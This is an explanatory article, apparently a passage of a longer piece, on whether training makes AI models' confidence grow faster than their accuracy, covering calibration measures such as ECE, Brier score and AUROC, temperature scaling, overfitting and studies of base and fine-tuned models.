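# Does more training make AI models more confident faster than it makes them accurate?

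## What it means for confidence to outrun accuracy

Large language models give right and wrong answers in much the same fluent prose, so a reader who cannot check an answer needs another sign of how far to trust it. One possible sign is the model's confidence, an estimate from 0% to 100% of how likely the answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Training changes both accuracy and confidence, but not necessarily at the same rate.

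Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured a model's accuracy and confidence before and after extra training. They gave science questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and asked it to add a confidence score to each answer. It answered 31.0% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 89.7%. They then trained it by self-distillation. In this method, a copy of the model sees extra help, such as an expert's demonstration, and the model learns to write what the copy writes without seeing that help itself. Accuracy rose to 49.1% and average confidence to 97.2%.

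Whether confidence outran accuracy here depends on whether one compares their gains or their final levels. Accuracy rose by 18.1 points and confidence by only 7.5, so the gap between them shrank from 58.7 points to 48.1. Zhang and colleagues write that this kind of training widens the gap, but it narrowed in their own figures for this case. Even so, the trained model was wrong on half of the questions while its average confidence was close to certainty.

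### Accuracy and three kinds of confidence

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, but because a model can decline to answer, the figure depends on whether declined questions are counted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of them correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate across all questions, but when the newer one answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one.

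Confidence is harder to pin down, since at least three different quantities go by that name.

Token confidence is the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, token confidence is the probability of the chosen option letter. For a longer answer, researchers multiply its token probabilities, and often take the geometric mean so that length alone does not lower the score.

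Sampled confidence comes from asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It is the share of answers that agree in meaning with the most common one. If 40 of 50 answers agree, sampled confidence is 0.8. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way to decide which free-text answers agree: two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.

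Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. It is the only one of the three signals that an ordinary user can see in a single reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the signals are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token confidence and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

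### Why the three disagree

Token confidence applies to a particular string of text. A model may put most of its probability on the United States as the answer but divide it between "USA", "the US" and "United States", so each string scores low even though the sampled answers all mean the same thing. Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer, so accuracy stayed the same. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

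A model's stated confidence is generated text, so training shapes the words "95% sure" as it shapes any other words. Ordinary training does not tie that number to the probabilities inside the network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. Simple classifiers that read the same models' internal activity separate right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance, so that activity contains some information about correctness that the stated confidence does not reflect.

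Sampled confidence measures how consistent a model's answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, on 48 graduate-level science questions. Each model's most common answer was right for 48% of the questions, but the larger model was more confident by this measure, with a mean agreement among its answers of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the smaller one.

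### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers usually show the gap between confidence and accuracy with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into groups by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

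The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, and it varies widely among recent models. In a chart-reading quiz from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time but stated an average confidence of 97.8%, a gap of 13.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of less than one point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a negative gap because it was right 97.1% of the time but stated an average confidence of 89.3%.

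A small gap can hide large errors that cancel, with too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by comparing confidence and accuracy within each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of groups, n_m is the number of answers in group m, and conf_m and acc_m are that group's average confidence and accuracy. A perfect ECE is zero. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence on multiple-choice questions in African languages. In English, the two kinds of confidence came out about equal. ECE has two known weaknesses, which are that it depends on how the answers are grouped and doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.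 A model could also score zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, though that confidence wouldn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The Brier score avoids that last problem. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, and z_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% each time scores 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models, and five did worse than that. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did not have the best Brier score, which went to Claude Opus 4.6.

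Most training minimises cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss reaches zero only at probability 1, so it keeps falling as the model grows surer of answers it already gets right. The loss acts on token probabilities, and affects the confidence a model states only to the extent that the training text contains statements of confidence.

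Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, however high that confidence is overall. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter version in which ties count for nothing. When they trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that call for software tools, the gap between confidence and accuracy barely moved, from 32.4 points to 32.0. But the strict measure fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because confidence had clustered so close to 100% that it no longer ranked the answers.

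### Three readings of the question

Confidence can grow faster than accuracy in three senses. The overconfidence gap can widen, meaning that average confidence gains more points than accuracy does. Expected calibration error (ECE) can rise, meaning that confidence and accuracy differ more on average, in either direction, within groups of predictions with similar confidence. Or average confidence on wrong answers can rise, which matters most to a person who has to catch them.

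Suppose that early in training a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right at a mean confidence of 0.80 and 40 wrong at a mean confidence of 0.60. Its overall mean confidence is 0.72, which is 12 points above its accuracy. Later in training, it gets 80 right at 0.90 and 20 wrong at 0.80, for an overall mean of 0.88 and a gap of 8 points. The gap has shrunk by a third, but the model's mean confidence in its wrong answers has risen from 0.60 to 0.80.

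ECE depends on how confidence is spread over the individual answers, so these averages do not determine it. Suppose the early model gives 55 answers at 0.90 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 45 answers at 0.50, of which 15 are right. More than one spread fits the later averages. In spread A, the model gives 72 answers at 0.95 (64 right) and 28 at 0.70 (16 right). In spread B, every right answer has a confidence of exactly 0.90 and every wrong one exactly 0.80.

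| | Early | Later, spread A | Later, spread B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Overconfidence gap | 12 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.147 | 0.136 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

ECE can fall by a third or double even when the gap and the confidence on wrong answers stay the same. Spread B has the worst ECE, but it would be the most useful to an informed user because a cut-off at 0.85 would catch every error. Spread A has a better ECE, although its confidence has become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

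Average confidence on wrong answers can rise even when the model becomes no more confident in any of them, because the set of wrong answers changes as the model learns. If 20 of the 40 early errors had a confidence of 0.40 and the other 20 had 0.80, and training corrected only the first group and left the others unchanged, the average would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. Tracking the same questions from one model to the next avoids this problem.

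*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the stated confidence of successive models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Between two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, errors fell from 322 to 89 out of 1,498 questions. Where Gemma 4 repeated Gemma 3's confident errors, confidence was only 2.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 32 questions that only Gemma 4 got wrong, its mean confidence was 90.8%. The newer model therefore made far fewer errors, but its remaining errors came with about as much confidence as before. Between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, by contrast, confidence on the confident errors that persisted fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. Comparisons between released models can't isolate a cause, since everything about their training may differ, but these show that both patterns occur.

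### Why ECE has a floor and confidence a ceiling

ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the overconfidence gap. The gap is the sum of confidence minus accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the predictions. ECE sums the absolute values of the same weighted terms, so negative terms can't cancel positive ones. A gap of 12 points therefore means an ECE of at least 0.12.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel proved the general version of this result in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019). They write the gap as confidence on wrong answers times the share of wrong answers, minus doubt on right answers times the share of right answers. For the early model, that is 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. For the later one, it is 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. Confidence on wrong answers rose by a third, but the gap shrank because the share of wrong answers halved.

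A model that is already almost certain has little room to become more confident, so gains in accuracy can reduce its expected calibration error (ECE). In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy a is below q, its ECE is q − a. At a fixed confidence of 0.98, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts ECE from 0.38 to 0.18 and the Brier score from 0.384 to 0.192, even though the model is no better at recognizing when it is wrong. Across 40 pairings of real models on test sets, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE. When they compared models at equal accuracy, the one that had looked better calibrated often no longer did.

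The same arithmetic applies to the opening case. Qwen3-8B began at 89.7% confidence, so its confidence could rise by at most 10.3 points, while its accuracy rose by 18.1. The gap had to shrink, regardless of how training affected the model's ability to judge its own answers.

Confidence can also fall while accuracy rises. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well models could match anonymous texts to their authors' ages. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with a mean confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, was right 63% of the time with a mean confidence of 64%. Not all new models follow this pattern. DeepSeek V4, from a Chinese laboratory, was the least accurate model tested when it had no information about the authors, and among the most confident.

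### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token in a large collection of documents, and cross-entropy loss penalises it for giving the actual token a low probability. OpenAI points out that these documents have no labels marking which statements are true. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests.

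Instruction tuning continues training the model on example requests paired with good replies, usually with the same loss function. The model learns to answer in the style of the example replies.

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give replies that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

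Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model tries each problem, often several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the basic form of RLVR, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, regardless of how confident the model was.

Accuracy can rise steeply from one training stage to the next. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed one open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, on school mathematics problems. The model solved 32.4% as a base model, 65.9% after instruction tuning and 82.2% after DPO. Confidence changes less regularly, and the stages affect it differently, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero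 and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

Longer reasoning happens when a model answers a question, not during training. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a user or developer can often set how many tokens they may use for this, called the reasoning budget. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, compared OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high settings, which have the same parameters and differ only in the computation used to answer. But reinforcement learning often teaches a model to reason at length, so comparing an older model with a newer "reasoning" model mixes the effect of training with the effect of longer reasoning.

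## Repeated training on the same labelled data

A classifier is a network that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for photographs. It learns from examples that people have labelled in advance, usually over many full passes, called epochs. Confidence here is the probability the network assigns to the class it chooses, much like a language model's token confidence on a multiple-choice question. After enough epochs, accuracy on new examples levels off, but confidence often keeps rising because of the cross-entropy loss.

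### Why the loss keeps falling

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. If d is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the other, confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If two classes' scores differ by 2, the model's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 0.88. If training doubles every score, the difference becomes 4 and confidence rises to 0.98. The same class still has the higher score, so accuracy stays the same.

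Doubling the score difference from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 when the network is right, but raises it from 2.13 to 4.02 when it is wrong. As long as the network gets some training examples wrong, those large penalties limit how far training increases the difference. If it were right on 90% of the examples, with the same score difference every time, the average loss would be lowest at a confidence of exactly 0.90, which is perfect calibration. Once the network gets every training example right, any further increase in the difference lowers the training loss.

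But the network still makes mistakes on new examples. Suppose it is right on all its training examples and on 90% of new ones, again with the same score difference every time:

| Score difference | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| Accuracy on new examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loss on training examples | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Loss on new examples | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

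The training loss suggests steady progress. On new examples, the network goes from slightly underconfident to 10 points overconfident without changing a single answer.

### How far the scores grow

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this growth has no limit for linear classifiers, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the input's features. If some set of weights separates the training classes perfectly, ordinary training makes the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps, while their sizes relative to one another settle down. The relative sizes determine the answers and the overall size determines the confidence, so the answers stabilise while confidence approaches 100%. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the gap between the model's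 confidence and 100% for the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes.

They also showed that the loss on the held-out set eventually grows without limit if training converges to a classifier that gets even one held-out example wrong. They observed the same pattern in a deeper network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the weights in its last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The network's error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

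Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising held-out loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and that developers should look at the error rate when deciding when to stop training. That is good advice if only the answers matter. But the model has got worse for anyone who relies on its probabilities, because it is more confident in its remaining mistakes.

The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed. Later experiments found similar growth beyond these cases. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls the process "naïve loss minimization" and links it to scores so large that they cause rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. According to *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), more precise arithmetic only postpones the problem, because the scores keep growing.

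Stopping early can prevent the overconfidence, at least in theory. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers with more parameters than training examples and with noisy labels, so that even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. If training stops at the right moment, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, but if training continues indefinitely, a calibration error remains however much data there is. In many of these problems, early stopping also reaches good accuracy with far fewer examples. However, the right moment depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, and the proof doesn't provide another way to find it.

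### Accuracy gained at the expense of probabilities

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers on small photographs in 100 classes. One was LeNet, an old design with 5 layers, and the other was a 110-layer ResNet, a design current at the time. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet.

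They also followed a ResNet through training. Halfway through, they made the training steps ten times smaller, and both the error rate and the loss on test images immediately dropped. Over the rest of the run, the test loss rose while the error rate fell further, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was gaining accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues supports the explanation based on growing scores. They increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should limit how far the scores can grow, and calibration kept improving well past the point where accuracy was best. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that size was the cause.

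### Temperature scaling and what its success shows

If the main problem is that all the scores are too large, dividing them all by one number should fix most of it. This method is called temperature scaling. After training, developers leave the network unchanged and find the divisor, called the temperature, that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples the network did not train on. A temperature of 2 turns a score difference of 4 back into 2, and a confidence of 0.98 back into 0.88. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy can't change.

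On the 110-layer ResNet, this single number cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Guo and colleagues also fitted a separate factor for each class, but the factors came out nearly equal and the result was no better. A more flexible method, with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out examples and raised ECE to 0.255. Most of the network's miscalibration therefore came from overall scale, which grows when training continues after the network has fitted its examples.

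Temperature scaling doesn't help a network tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With two classes, dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 lowers every confidence but keeps the answers in the same order, so discrimination (AUROC) doesn't change. The method is still standard, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective way to correct calibration after training. It needs labelled examples, as *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) points out, and a temperature that suits those examples may not suit harder or less familiar ones.

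### Fine-tuned language models

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models become better calibrated as they learn a task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, two early models, tiny by current standards, to classify film reviews, news articles, questions by topic, and pairs of sentences. The models answered by filling in a blank, and their confidence was the probability they assigned to the word they chose.

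The experiments varied six factors: the difficulty of the task, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of parameters that training could change, the size of the model, and whether it had any pretraining. In each case, what mattered was how closely the model fitted its training data. Chen and colleagues describe two states:

- In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, but at different speeds. ECE goes up when confidence rises faster and down when accuracy does.
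- In the over-fitted state, accuracy barely changes while confidence keeps rising, so ECE increases.

Average confidence on wrong answers rose in both states. In the under-fitted state, part of that rise could come from a change in which answers are wrong. That explanation is weaker in the over-fitted state, where accuracy hardly changes.

There were exceptions. When training changed only a short set of added prompt values and not the model itself, accuracy and confidence rose almost together and ECE fell as the number of values grew. T5's confidence also fell at first as it received more training examples, and rose only later.

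The largest gaps appeared on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained T5 on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They then tested it on MNLI and on two harder datasets for the same task. HANS contains sentences that mislead a model relying on shortcuts such as shared words, and ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool models.

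| | MNLI | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 55.1% | 31.3% |
| Average confidence | 94.9% | 92.4% | 85.6% |
| Confidence on right answers | 96.5% | 94.0% | 83.8% |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 84.1% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| ECE | 0.084 | 0.373 | 0.543 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.289 | 0.442 |

On ANLI, T5 did no better than guessing among three options, yet its average confidence was above 85%, and slightly higher when it was wrong than when it was right. Temperature scaling removed two-thirds of the calibration error on MNLI but less than a fifth on ANLI. No single temperature could have calibrated T5 on both datasets, because its confidence was only 9 points lower on ANLI but its accuracy was 55 points lower.

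### Longer training does not always do much harm

Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-2, a small language model first released in 2019. Durai trained it for 3,000 steps on a small set of Wikipedia articles and repeated the run five times. In every run, confidence rose through the middle of training while calibration got worse. ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058 on Wikipedia text and from about 0.033 to 0.040 on news articles.

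These changes are consistent across the runs but very small. On Wikipedia text, the difference between confidence and accuracy grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Confidence, which Durai measured as how far the model's predictions were from giving every token equal probability, rose by 0.5%. That is equivalent to going from a choice among 3.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 3.7. Durai warns that developers may be releasing models in their least reliable phase. A short experiment on one small model is weak evidence for this, and Durai acknowledges that the phases may not appear in larger models.

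Evidence from image models also suggests that the problem isn't inevitable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied, even after temperature scaling. The two best-calibrated designs did not use convolutions, the operation at the core of a ResNet, so the researchers suggested that a network's design is a major factor in its calibration.

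They also separated the amount of pretraining data from the length of pretraining. More data made little consistent difference to calibration. When one model's pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 both times. Longer training did worsen calibration, as the earlier work would predict. With about ten times as many pretraining steps, one model's error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6%, while its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028. For most uses the longer training is still better, since the drop in errors is much larger than the rise in miscalibration.

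### Repeated passes in current language models

Large-scale pretraining has mostly not caused this kind of overconfidence, because a model sees most of its text only once or a few times and can't fit all of it perfectly. That may change as developers run short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training for many epochs on a fixed set of documents, and warns that models trained this way for long enough start to memorise, which raises their loss on held-out text. But repetition can be useful in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many passes over a small set of long worked solutions can beat a single pass over a larger set.

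How much repetition raises confidence depends on what the model could already do. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted multiple-choice science questions by whether Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on each group separately. With questions it could already answer, the model's accuracy on test questions levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept climbing. With questions it couldn't answer, accuracy and confidence rose together. On a test of unfamiliar questions, the model trained on what it already knew averaged more than 85% confidence on both its right and its wrong answers. The other model's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

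As in the two-class example, a model that already answers a training question correctly can lower its loss on that question only by becoming more confident. Removing such questions from the training set improved calibration on one test and worsened it on another. Keeping them and adding a penalty for high confidence only on those questions worked better. On multiple-choice tests, this cut Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 65% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without lowering accuracy.

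Easy material had a similar effect in mathematics. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained a base version of the same model for four epochs on 12,000 competition problems that came with final answers but no working. They counted how often it solved new problems in one try, and how often at least one of about 4,000 tries was right.

| | One try | About 4,000 tries |
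|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 4.4% | 82.5% |
| After epoch 2 | 5.3% | 80.0% |
| After epoch 3 | 6.5% | 79.2% |
| After epoch 4 | 7.4% | 63.0% |

The model became more likely to answer correctly on its first try but less likely to find the right answer over many tries. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, it has a 98% chance of producing it at least once in 4,000 tries. If further training moves probability to a wrong answer and leaves the right one with only 0.0001, that chance drops to 33%, although success on a single try barely changes. The model's token confidence in its preferred answer rose with each epoch, and by the end only a small share of its most confident answers were right. By late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems was already reducing success over many tries. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same decline.

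The effect on how well confidence ranks answers is much less clear. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters on translation, question answering and mathematics, using twelve confidence scores. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. Scores based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, while those based on agreement between repeated outputs tended towards underconfidence, so the same training can appear to cause either problem depending on the score. Between the first and last epochs, the ranking got worse in 110 combinations, but the decline was statistically significant in only two.

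## Pretraining and model size

Image classifiers and fine-tuned language models can become overconfident when they fit the same examples repeatedly. Pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss, but base models' confidence on short answers usually stays close to their accuracy.

### Why miscalibration raises the loss

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.70 on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If only the choice between "right" and "wrong" counts, a confidence of p has an average loss of

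$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

When 60% of a model's answers are correct, the average log loss of its confidence is lowest at a confidence of 0.60, where it is 0.673. It rises to 0.696 at 0.70 and 1.229 at 0.95. A model that reports 70% for such answers could therefore reduce its loss by reporting 60% whenever it would have reported 70%, without learning anything new about the questions.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no predictions. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that adjusts its probabilities without looking at the question can lower its expected loss on new examples. If answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, no other number would lower the loss for that group. Otherwise, replacing 70% with the group's actual accuracy would. Similarly,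 if simple, smooth corrections can lower the loss only slightly, the calibration error must be small. A model can therefore be well calibrated even if it has learned little and its loss is far from the lowest possible.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, a simple classifier whose predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve. One class has values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. No S-shaped curve fits those steps, so even the curve with the lowest loss is miscalibrated.

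Deep networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers can compute a correction. Błasiok and colleagues argue heuristically that a well-trained network should already have made any correction this easy. They proved this only for an idealised kind of training that finds the lowest possible sum of the loss and a complexity penalty.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test for easy corrections to a language model's predictions. The test leaves the model unchanged, fits corrections to its predictions and measures how much they reduce the loss on held-out text. Any reduction proves the model had at least that much calibration error. Finding no reduction doesn't rule out calibration error, because a better correction might exist.

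### From tokens to meanings

A base model computes probabilities for tokens, so this argument could explain why its token confidence is well calibrated. Sampled confidence is harder to explain because it depends on the combined probability of all wordings of an answer, which the model never computes.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to the meanings of answers. Suppose a model has 70% sampled confidence on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right for only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely. To do so, it would have to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, before it has written any answer, so it would need an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up giving that answer.

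The argument has three steps, and only the first has a full proof:

1. A model's sampled confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved this for any way of grouping answers.
2. The correction is easy if the model can estimate, at each point in its reply, how likely it is to end with its most common answer. They proved that a small added circuit could then compute the corrected probabilities, but not that training would find that circuit.
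3. Pretraining leaves no easy corrections unmade. This is an assumption, which a theorem about idealised training partly supports.

The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the pretraining text. Under these assumptions, a base model should be well calibrated when it answers directly. The argument gives no reason to expect good calibration after preference training or RLVR, which don't minimise a proper loss. It also gives no reason to expect good calibration when a model reasons before answering, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before reasoning.

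### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets covered school mathematics, harder mathematics, trivia, and short factual questions chosen to be difficult. Each prompt contained five example answers and called for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

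Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. The style of answer made little difference. The models' calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, so the more accurate models were more confident by about the same amount.

For these models, neither the overconfidence gap nor the calibration error grows with ability. Confidence on wrong answers can still rise, even if calibration is perfect. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is also 80% confident in its wrong answers.

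Reasoning worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident. On the school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, though the answers often agreed only weakly. For example, if 30 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter among different wrong ones, the most common answer is right but sampled confidence is only 60%. Models with instruction or preference training were also underconfident on the school problems when they reasoned, but they were overconfident on the harder ones.

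To test the proposed mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable parameters to five base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They trained these parameters to predict, from the question alone, how often the original model would give each final answer, a task that didn't require knowing which answer was right. The original models were well calibrated where these predictions were accurate and poorly calibrated where they weren't, which was mostly when the models used step-by-step reasoning.

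They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and an instruction-tuned version, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. This fits the theory, though the comparison covers only one model family.

More recent results also show small calibration errors for sampled confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.069 on trivia questions for Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and less than 0.03 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

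### Larger models and longer pretraining

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that larger versions of T5 were usually both more accurate and better calibrated, whereas Guo and colleagues had found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated. The paper suggested that the amount of data no longer limited the training of language models.

The best-known of these early studies, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), measured token confidence on multiple-choice questions in Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with size and with example questions in the prompt. To be well calibrated, the models also needed to see the lettered options before choosing, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Across the tasks in BIG-bench, a large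 collection of tests, a model's accuracy on a task had no noticeable correlation with its calibration on that task.

Zhu and colleagues examined model size and training time separately, using Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that all saw the same text in the same order. Pythia's developers also released checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training. The researchers measured token confidence on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

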